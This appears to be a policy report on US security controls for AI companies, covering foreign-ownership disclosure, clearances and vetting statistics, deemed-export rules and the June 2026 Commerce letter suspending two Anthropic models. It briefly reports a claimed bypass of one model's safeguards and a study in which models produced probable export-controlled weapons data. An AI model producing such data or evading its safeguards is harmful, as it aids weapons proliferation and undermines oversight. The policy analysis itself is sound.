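For decades a company that did only unclassified work did not have to tell DCSA who owned it. Congress decided to change this in section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. Mondaq quotes the legislators' explanation, which named Russia and China as rivals trying to gain access to sensitive defence information and technology through contractors. A provision a year later required companies to control risks from foreign ownership throughout a contract.

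The Department of Defense set out its internal procedure in DoD Instruction 5205.87, issued in May 2024. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the buying office tells DCSA which bidders are still in contention before it chooses a winner. DCSA then has 25 business days to report on each one and propose any remedy. The Defense Intelligence Agency separately assesses foreign threats to the most important purchases. Once a remedy is in place, DCSA reviews the company every year.

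Contractors will have to meet the requirements only once these appear in their contracts. The department proposed the necessary clauses on 7 May 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. The rule would apply to contracts, and subcontracts at any tier, worth more than $5 million. A bidder would have to file an SF 328, and the department could not award, modify or extend the contract unless DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. A company that needed a remedy would have to agree to it before the award and carry it out within 90 days.

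Ownership changes during the contract bring tighter deadlines. A contractor that concludes a change may put it under FOCI would have three business days to report the foreign owner's name. If DCSA then notified the contractor of a risk, the contractor would have ten business days to start acting on the agency's recommendations.

The test for companies without a clearance is also looser than the test for classified work. Since there is no classified information to protect, officials would ask whether a foreign interest could create a risk to national security or to "sensitive data, systems, or processes". Covington objects that the rule defines none of these terms. The proposed definition of a foreign interest includes every individual who is not a US citizen or national. A founder with permanent residence would therefore count as a foreign interest in an ownership review, even though export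 law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

DCSA would have less authority under section 847 than it has over classified contracts, where it grants or refuses the clearance. DCSA's *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* explains that the agency authorises nothing under the section and only gives the buying office information about risk. Different offices could therefore reach different conclusions about the same investor. Covington sees this as a particular problem for funds that own several defence suppliers.

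The most important part of the rule for AI companies is that it exempts contracts for commercial products and services, unless a senior official decides that a particular contract puts national security or sensitive data at risk. The department has not said who that official will be. A chatbot that the public can also buy looks like a commercial service, so a vendor could sell millions of dollars' worth of subscriptions for unclassified use without filing anything. A contract to build a custom model for the military would be more likely to fall under the rule.

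The department's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the exemption. To justify covering any commercial contracts, it argued that the risk comes from who owns a company and "not necessarily what is being procured". If so, a foreign-influenced vendor is as concerning when it sells an ordinary product as when it builds a special one. But Congress wrote the exemption into the law, so the department can only decide how often to override it.

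The comment period closed on 6 July 2026, more than six years after Congress passed section 847. The rule is not yet final, according to *Unclassified Defense Contractors* (2026), an article by the law firm Bradley. Lawyers do not yet know when the rule will take effect or how it will treat existing contracts.

### Can the agency handle the cases?

The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. Officials started with the 3,774 firms that win non-commercial awards above $5 million in an average year, then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder. The estimate counts only the subcontractors. Adding the bidders brings the total to about 45,000, on the same assumptions. Neither figure includes commercial contracts that the senior official might bring under the rule.

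DCSA (2024) had already planned for growth on this scale. A fact sheet from its counterintelligence office, which studies the threat of foreign spying through ownership stakes, compares the workload at the time with the workload it expected in 2025 and 2026.

| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Companies DCSA processes | 2,500 | 43,000 |
| Counterintelligence reviews a year | More than 200 | 4,300 |
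| Time allowed for a review | 25 days | 12 days |
| Counterintelligence analysts | 10 | 80 |

On these figures, each analyst would handle about 54 reviews a year, up from about 20, with half the time for each. The plan can work only if most cases are simple or software does much of the sorting.

The staffing figures in the GAO audit do not show how many of the 80 analysts DCSA has hired, because they cover all of its industrial security work. That workforce grew from 403 to 479 in fiscal year 2025. Of the new posts, 42 were at headquarters, and officials said these were partly for section 847. DCSA says it has the resources it needs, but its record on inspections is a reason for doubt. In 2023 it told its superiors that it could properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies, and the department adopted none of its proposals for more staff.

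In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish clearance and ownership vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It also aims to have remedies in place after an average of 45 days. Meeting these targets depends on a new computer system that the agency hopes to have fully working by the end of fiscal year 2027. Users of the present system told GAO that it is slow, often goes down and contains inaccurate data.

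DCSA plans to use AI in vetting. Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, said in June that it could cut parts of the process from months to hours, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). He described software that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human. This could help trace shareholders through public records, but it is less obvious how it would help an official decide whether a board observer has too much influence.

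### The argument over wider disclosure

The department mainly argues that it cannot manage risks it does not know about. It says that foreign adversaries have used ownership of uncleared contractors to gain access to unclassified but sensitive information, intellectual property and important technology. The argument has some force for AI, because the training methods and model weights that a rival would want are not classified. The department estimated the rule's paperwork in detail but did not quantify the thefts it would prevent.

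Contractors object first to the amount of work. The department estimates the burden of the form and the filing system at about $8.1 million, and expects a bidder to take ten minutes to confirm that its information is current. Completing the form correctly to begin with can take far longer. At the March meeting, Jane Dinkel, speaking for industry, singled out Question 11, which covers agreements with foreign persons. She said companies spend months gathering details of ordinary commercial deals that have no bearing on security, and asked DCSA to narrow the question. This would be a particular burden for an AI company because, read literally, the question could cover its foreign corporate customers, the publishers that license text to it and the owners of the data centres it rents abroad.

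Dinkel also asked for more time to report significant changes than the 30 days cleared companies now get. The proposed rule would give some contractors three days. A listed company may not know who its owners are at any given moment because its shares trade throughout the day.

The remedies could cost companies more than the forms. The department declared the cost of remedies outside the scope of the rule, which leaves open whether a contractor can recover any of it from the government. A fixed cost like this is hardest on smaller suppliers, and the department estimates that 57 percent of the affected companies are small businesses. Mondaq's *DoD Proposes To Expand FOCI Disclosure And Mitigation Requirements To Unclassified Contracts* (2026) calls the rule "a significant new administrative burden" on bidders. Lawyers and trade groups also warn that the rule could delay purchases, according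 to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Morris adds that companies may use a competitor's foreign shareholders against it when they challenge an award.

Investors also object to remedies for foreign ownership, because these can take away the information and influence that a foreign fund usually wants when it buys a stake in a start-up. Bradley advises buyers and lenders to allow for this loss when they value a deal. If the start-up later bids for defence work, the fund's stake may be less useful than what it paid for, and a cautious fund might not invest at all. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has been able to measure the effect because the rule is not yet in force.

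Even if some investors do stay away, security could improve or worsen. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies struggling to raise money are especially exposed to foreign influence. A rule that drove off harmless foreign investors could leave such companies more dependent on those with motives other than profit. The department has tried to address this by introducing companies to investors it has already vetted, through a marketplace it set up in 2020. The Research Service lists options for Congress both to extend the checks and to scale them back so that more companies can compete for defence contracts.

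## Who vets the staff, and how well does vetting find the people it looks for?

A company can meet every condition on foreign ownership and still employ someone who steals from it. DCSA also vets individual employees, but only the minority who need access to classified information for their work. The employer has to check everyone else, with fewer sources and less legal freedom than DCSA has.

### How a person gets a clearance

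A person can get a personnel clearance only if a government agency or a company with a facility clearance sponsors them for a job that requires access to classified information. Federal rules forbid contractors to build up a reserve of cleared staff, so an AI company could not seek clearances for all its researchers as a precaution.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about addresses and jobs over the past ten years, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. A deliberately false answer is a crime. The government has used this form and two related ones for over 30 years and is now merging them, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform.

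Investigators then check the answers. For a Secret clearance they rely mainly on records, such as fingerprints, police files and credit reports. For Top Secret they also interview applicants and people who know them. DCSA carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Overbaugh, then the agency's acting director, told Congress that its workload in fiscal year 2025 included 426,400 Secret investigations and 142,800 Top Secret ones (*Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*, 2026).

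Officials decide whether to clear an applicant using Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Officials weigh the applicant's life as a whole and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

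The guideline on foreign influence is often the hardest for AI staff to satisfy. Officials ask whether a relationship with someone abroad, such as a parent or sibling, would let a foreign government pressure or tempt the applicant. They consider which country it is, how close the contact is and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. Having a relative abroad is not in itself disqualifying. The guideline on outside activities covers work for foreign companies, so Linwei Ding's job offer from a Beijing start-up would have been a serious concern if he had held a clearance.

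Rejected applicants receive written reasons and can reply to them. A contractor's employee can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

### How long it takes

Between April and June 2026, the average investigation took 57 days in the tier that includes Secret clearances and 82 days in the tier that includes Top Secret. Those figures exclude the paperwork beforehand and the decision afterwards. In the previous quarter, the whole process took about 85 and 148 days for the fastest 90% of cases. Contractors' staff wait longer; ClearanceJobs reported 197 and 243 days for industry applicants.

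All these numbers call for caution. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 40 and 60 days for the fastest 90 percent of investigations, while the main report for the same quarter gives 49 and 67. When GAO checked a sample of the government's timeliness statistics from 2024, it found 86 percent inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a faulty calculation method that made the times published for 2020 to 2024 too short. Agencies say they have since corrected it.

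Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that initial Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between 2022 and 2025. Some of the apparent increase in the last year may come from a correction to how the times were measured. The computer system meant to speed up vetting was due in 2019, but the Department of Defense now aims to finish developing it in fiscal year 2027. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on it and the old systems it is supposed to replace.

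Many people do not wait for a final decision, because officials can grant an interim Secret clearance while the investigation continues. Overbaugh promised wider use of automated rules to grant them. Interim clearances could be one reason some AI vendors report such quick access to secret networks. The drawback is that people see secrets before anyone has finished checking their questionnaires.

Automation is also spreading to final decisions. By June, 39 of the 68 agencies the Council wants to sign up were using a service that settles simple cases without manual review. The AI that DCSA plans to use in vetting should help most with applicants whose records are complete and clean. A carefully prepared foreign agent would also try to have such records, so faster processing does not by itself make vetting better at finding one.

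### Checks that continue after the decision

Investigators used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It relies instead on continuous vetting, in which software searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts a security officer when something changes. In April DCSA was due to begin enrolling the staff of cleared companies in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

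Continuous vetting closes the long gap between checks, which matters because a person's debts or loyalties can change within months of a clearance. Investigators still have to follow up the alerts, and the Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of alert cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

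### Why non-citizens are generally ineligible

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for US citizens, so even long-term permanent residents do not qualify. A citizen of another country may owe it legal duties, and American investigators may be unable to check what that person did there.

The order's one narrow exception lets an agency give a non-citizen limited access if the person has special expertise that a particular project needs. For contractors' staff, the rules also require that no suitable citizen is readily available, and the access can go no higher than Secret. The access covers only information that the United States could release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British researcher might meet these conditions, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly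 could not, because the United States does not share military secrets with China.

Naturalised citizens are eligible for clearances on the same terms as people born in the country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Georgetown estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. This figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it does not measure how many researchers are ineligible. It suggests, though, that a company could not simply staff all its frontier research with people who qualify for clearances.

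### What an employer can find out

In an ordinary commercial background check, a screening firm confirms an applicant's identity, right to work, past jobs and degrees, and searches American court records. Some employers add a credit report or a search of sanctions lists. The firm cannot search intelligence files and often cannot get foreign police records. It usually does not ask about relatives in other countries or interview people who know the applicant.

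The check may therefore miss the facts that matter most in an espionage case. Lyons told senators that a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military, because nobody has to disclose it. A check before hiring also covers only what a person has done up to then. Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before his first known upload, so even a perfect check that year would not have found the theft.

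Frontier AI companies have begun to hire for counter-intelligence jobs, which mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Former intelligence officers can teach staff to recognise an approach from a foreign agent and can investigate suspicious behaviour, but they lose their access to government files when they change jobs.

### How California law limits confidential checks

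Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports. An employer that orders such a report from an outside firm must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and offer a copy of the result. These protections help anyone who might lose a job because a screening firm confused them with someone of the same name.

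The law is awkward for a company that wants to check its staff for foreign influence. A report might mention a suspicious contact or reveal how investigators learned of it, and someone who really was a foreign agent could ask for a copy. For this reason, Lyons argued that the law in effect prevents such checks, and he wants Congress to override it.

Lyons's conclusion is too broad. The law allows a foreign-influence check if the employee consents, and its disclosure rules do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the employee of wrongdoing. Google could therefore have commissioned a confidential report on Ding once it had grounds to suspect him. The law does impede routine, secret screening of employees who are not under suspicion, but it is debatable whether employers should have that power at all.

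Just Security proposes a narrower change. Congress would override the procedural rules that cause the difficulty, only for defined sensitive roles, and leave the other protections in place. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the findings, and give the company only a recommendation about access.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 makes that second arrangement possible. Section 4(c) directed the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. According to the White House text, the partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, so agencies could comply without offering any. The memorandum does not specify what the help would be, which employees it would cover or whether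 they would have to consent.

The deadline fell in early October, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting scheme by the start of December. Agencies may have made private arrangements with individual companies. The public measures since June deal with other matters:

- On 30 September, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards.
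- In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI security incidents.

Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Department of Defense and the White House budget office on 7 October. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked the department to find out from AI companies what counterintelligence measures they have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. His letter suggests that Congress, at least, had seen no such survey four months after the memorandum.

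Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in late September that would make some of this reporting compulsory. It would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts from the department and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to describe their personnel vetting and insider-threat measures when they bid and confirm the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The department would also issue guidance, which Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes as voluntary. As reported, the bill would not set a minimum standard for vetting.

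### Full clearances and partial checks

A range of partial checks falls between a commercial check and a clearance, and these borrow from the clearance process. Just Security recommends matching the check to the harm that a person's access could cause. Most employees would only have their legal status checked and their names searched on sanctions lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo vetting close to Directive 4, with a detailed questionnaire and repeated checks.

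| | Full clearance | Clearance-like check | Ordinary commercial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have one | US citizens with a sponsor and a need for classified access | Any employee, within employment law | Any applicant or employee |
| Main sources | Questionnaire, government and private records, interviews for Top Secret | Questionnaire, public records, possibly government help | Identity, jobs, degrees, US court records |
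| Who decides | Government officials | The employer, possibly on government advice | The employer |
| Later checks | Continuous vetting | Depends on the scheme | Uncommon |
| Remedy after a refusal | Written reasons and an appeal | No settled procedure | Right to see the report and dispute errors |

Non-citizens can take a partial check, which is a large advantage for AI companies. It also costs less and does not require a classified contract. But an employer acting alone cannot search government files, so it relies heavily on what employees choose to disclose.

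Government help would fill that gap but create a fairness problem. Someone who is refused a clearance learns why and can contest the decision. If an intelligence agency gave a company an unfavourable recommendation about an engineer, the engineer might be told nothing, and the company might not know the reason either. An agency's mistake about someone's cousin or former classmate could end that person's career without anyone noticing. A workable scheme would need some form of appeal, perhaps to a reviewer who can see the classified findings.

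Detailed questionnaires also produce records worth stealing. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had broken into its personnel office and reached sensitive information, including vetting files, on over 22 million people. An AI company that collected details of its researchers' debts, affairs and foreign relatives would hold information that could be used to pressure them, and would have to guard it as carefully as its models.

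### Clearing the wrong person

A clearance shows that officials trust someone with secrets, but it is no evidence that the person understands the work. A support arrangement at Microsoft depended on overlooking this difference. The news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers abroad, including in China, to help maintain the Department of Defense's cloud systems. The rules kept those engineers from accessing the systems directly, so Microsoft employed "digital escorts", cleared Americans who took the engineers' instructions and entered the commands.

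Many of the escorts knew far less about software than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts were trusting that the engineers' work was not malicious but could not really tell. ProPublica did not identify any theft or sabotage through the arrangement, but its reporting showed that someone with no clearance could in effect operate a military system through someone who had one.

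Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the department then banned the practice for all its vendors. In December 2025 Congress put the ban into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The ban on indirect access covers arrangements like the escorts.

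The ban protects the place where a model runs. Like the citizenship rules for sensitive cloud data, it doesn't seem to cover a researcher who only helps train the commercial model. Export licensing might restrict that researcher's access, but it falls under a different law with a different purpose.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When spies are rare, most of the people flagged by even a good check will be innocent. The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who all take a lie-detector test. The Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supported for this kind of screening.

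If examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of spies, 8 of the 10 spies would fail, and so would 1,598 innocent employees. If examiners required stronger signs of deception before failing anyone, only 39 innocent employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The Council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

The same arithmetic applies to background checks. Take an invented AI company with 3,000 staff, 3 of whom are foreign agents. Its check detects 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

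- Agents flagged: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- Innocent staff flagged: 2,997 × 0.05 = about 150
- Chance that a flagged person is an agent: 2.4 ÷ 152.3 = about 1.6 percent

About 62 of every 63 people flagged are innocent. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 5 percent of its staff and could still be employing an agent. If the check looks for foreign ties, the innocent people it flags will mainly be immigrants and people with family abroad.

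A flag is still informative, because it multiplies an employee's 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent by about 16. If the company ran a second, independent check with the same error rates on the 152 people it flagged, about 9 would be flagged again, and about 2 of those, or roughly one in five, would be agents. However, the two checks together would find only 64 percent of agents. The second check also has to use different evidence, because someone with a well-prepared false history could pass two checks that both rely on it.

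Concentrating checks on sensitive jobs also helps. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 staff can copy the model weights, and one of the three agents is among them. The same check on those 100 would produce about 5 false alarms and have an 80 percent chance of finding the agent. A security team can look closely at five or six people without harming their careers, but it could hardly do that for 150.

These results depend on the invented rates, and nobody knows the true ones. Measuring what share of spies a background check catches would require knowing how many it misses. The assumed 80 percent is probably generous for a check that relies mainly on public records.

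### Spies who passed

Some of the most damaging American spies held high-level clearances for years. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and the FBI never polygraphed him in that time. Ana Montes was already working with Cuban intelligence when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph test in 1994 and kept her access until 2001.

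Vetting failed at different stages in these cases. Montes was already an agent when the government cleared her, so the initial vetting failed. No check in 1962 could have found that Ames would become a spy 23 years later, so in his case the later checks failed. All three were US citizens, so a rule against foreign staff would not have excluded any of them.

In a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig examined 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offences between 1947 and 2015. Many of them held clearances, but people who steal classified information usually need a clearance to reach it. Known spies are a tiny fraction of the millions of people who held clearances over that period, but the study could not count spies who were never caught. The study alone therefore does not show whether vetting works.

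Defenders of vetting argue that much of its benefit is invisible because it comes from deterrence. A person with something to hide may never apply, and an employee who expects regular checks may turn down an offer from a foreign intelligence service. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might deter people and prompt confessions, but it found little scientific evidence of how large the effect was. Deterrence would probably be weaker at an AI company whose staff expect only one check, before they are hired.

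Later checks can also add information that was unavailable at the start. In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than his salary could explain, and a colleague reported his spending to CIA security that year. The agency was slow to follow up the report. Investigators eventually compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the pattern helped identify him as a spy. He was arrested in 1994, more than four years after the colleague's report.

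## When does a foreign employee's access to an AI model count as an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The rule covers an engineer on a temporary work visa, however long they have lived in the country, but not a permanent resident. An engineer covered by the rule may still need a government licence to open a file containing controlled technology after passing every background check.

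Aerospace firms, chipmakers and universities have worked under the rule for decades. It is much less clear what counts as controlled technology at an AI company, or whether someone who types a question into a model has received any. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a very broad view of both, and for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not use its two newest models.

### Two sets of export rules

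The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence items. They treat foreign employees differently.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls |
| Coverage | Dual-use goods, software and technology | Defence items, and the technical data needed to design, make or operate them |
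| Country that counts for a foreign employee | The most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country of past or present citizenship, and any of current permanent residency |
| Chinese nationals | The company must apply for a licence if the technology requires one | Policy of denial |

If an engineer was born in Iran but later became a German citizen and gave up the Iranian passport, a release to that engineer is an export to Germany under the EAR. Under the ITAR, it is also an export to Iran, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse it.

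### What is controlled inside an AI company

Model weights fit the law most easily. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration added them to the Commerce Control List in January 2025. The entry, numbered 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level BIS believed no model had yet reached (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*). Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, though the rule exempted some permanent employees from the deemed-export licence requirement.

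That control no longer exists. Commerce said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and regulations that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Commerce also dropped a companion provision that had extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad.

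Technology that appears on no control list usually needs no export licence. However, Georgetown's CSET notes that "catch-all" controls require a licence to export even unlisted software and technology for use in missiles or in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Commerce can also tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

The deemed-export rule covers controlled, unpublished source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Under the ITAR, some training data may count as technical data. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives the example of a dataset that reveals a listed weapon's performance or the thresholds it uses for targeting. A company that adapts a model for the military could easily hold such data, even if its commercial training data contains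 nothing similar.

A model's answers are the hardest case. Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that both sets of rules define controlled information by what it contains, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Their group at the Law Reform Institute and a former State Department classification expert tested models from four leading American developers by asking plain questions about several categories of weapon, without trying to trick the models. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

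The test shows that a model can produce such material, but not how often it does. It also doesn't show how useful the material is, because nobody built anything from the answers. Many answers repeat public information, which export law exempts. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published.

If they are right, the company is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model. Civil liability under export law is strict, so a company could be liable for an answer it never intended its model to give. The risk may be greater with employees than with outside users, because employees often work with unreleased models that are more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards.

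### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had recently released two models: Fable 5, for the general public, and the more specialised Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Press reports identified that company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

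At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either of two AI models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

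The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. None of these reasons concerned the conduct of Anthropic's staff.

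In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, the specialised model, without a licence. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5, the consumer model, did not change, so for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5. Officials seem to have worried much more about customers than about staff, who lost access because the first letter covered every foreign person.

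Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for these and future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable became available again to users abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

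### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Commerce relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country.

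Commerce also had to treat remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

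Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the strongest reply Commerce could make, which is that a rival with access could use distillation to obtain much of what the weights contain. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. BIS has also said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The comparison to object code is a good one, although distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program by hand.

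A foreign engineer who can open the weights has probably received technology in the legal sense, and that access would need a licence if Commerce controlled the weights. An employee who only types prompts is in much the same position as a customer, and the case for calling this access an export is weak. But if the model answers with controlled information, the company may have made a deemed export, even if the model itself is not controlled.

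An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate dispute, but it could still rely on the same legal theory in a future letter.

### What has followed

No published rule specifies when a foreign employee at an AI company needs a licence to use a model. The November regulations address remote access to advanced chips by restricting supplies to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They don't affect a Chinese national who works for an American laboratory, because they apply based on where the customer company or its ultimate parent is located, not its employees' nationality.

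The regulations may still matter for models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to treat selling computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, but appears to claim authority over such sales in the new rule. If the courts accept this, Commerce will find it easier to argue that remote use of a model is an export too.

For new models, the administration relies on an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on early users. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials completed the detailed framework in early August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open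 Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Companies face some pressure to join the voluntary process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June letter, and said that such letters do not need their review.

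A rule aimed directly at foreign employees is still possible. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from access to frontier models, but left the idea out of the June order because industry objected.

### What goes into a technology control plan

Companies usually manage deemed exports through a technology control plan. BIS guidance lists six elements. An AI company might apply them as follows:

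- Management commitment: a senior executive is responsible for the plan and can halt a project that breaches it.
- Physical security: badges and locked rooms keep unauthorised staff away from screens and machines that hold controlled material.
- Information security: permissions for weights, code, training data and test results match each person's export status.
- Personnel screening: the company finds out who is a foreign person and of which country, checks names against sanctions lists, and looks harder at people in sensitive roles.
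- Training: researchers learn to recognise a test result that may be controlled, and whom to tell.
- Self-evaluation: auditors compare actual permissions with the plan and with any licences, and the company considers reporting breaches to the government.

Khawam and Schnabel would change the information security element by having AI companies record what staff type into internal models and what the models return. They propose this because an ordinary access log shows who opened which file, but an internal model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Records of these exchanges would discourage misuse, help the company detect violations and support any report to the government.

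Logging a model's answers has limits. Deciding whether a technical answer is export-controlled can take an expert hours, so a company cannot check every answer before an employee reads it. A log usually reveals a release only after it has happened. It also gathers the most sensitive answers in one place, and its reviewers must themselves be eligible to see them.

Khawam and Schnabel also want the depth of vetting to match each person's access. They take the middle level, for staff who use or test unreleased models, from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which does not bar someone from defence technical data because of nationality alone. An employer can instead rely on a security clearance from its own government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business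 or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the employee might pass material on.

The State Department wrote section 126.18 for foreign companies that employ people of several nationalities and already have permission to hold American defence data, so a laboratory in San Francisco cannot use it to give technical data to a foreign engineer without a licence. Khawam and Schnabel borrow only its questions, which cover what someone does as well as where they come from.

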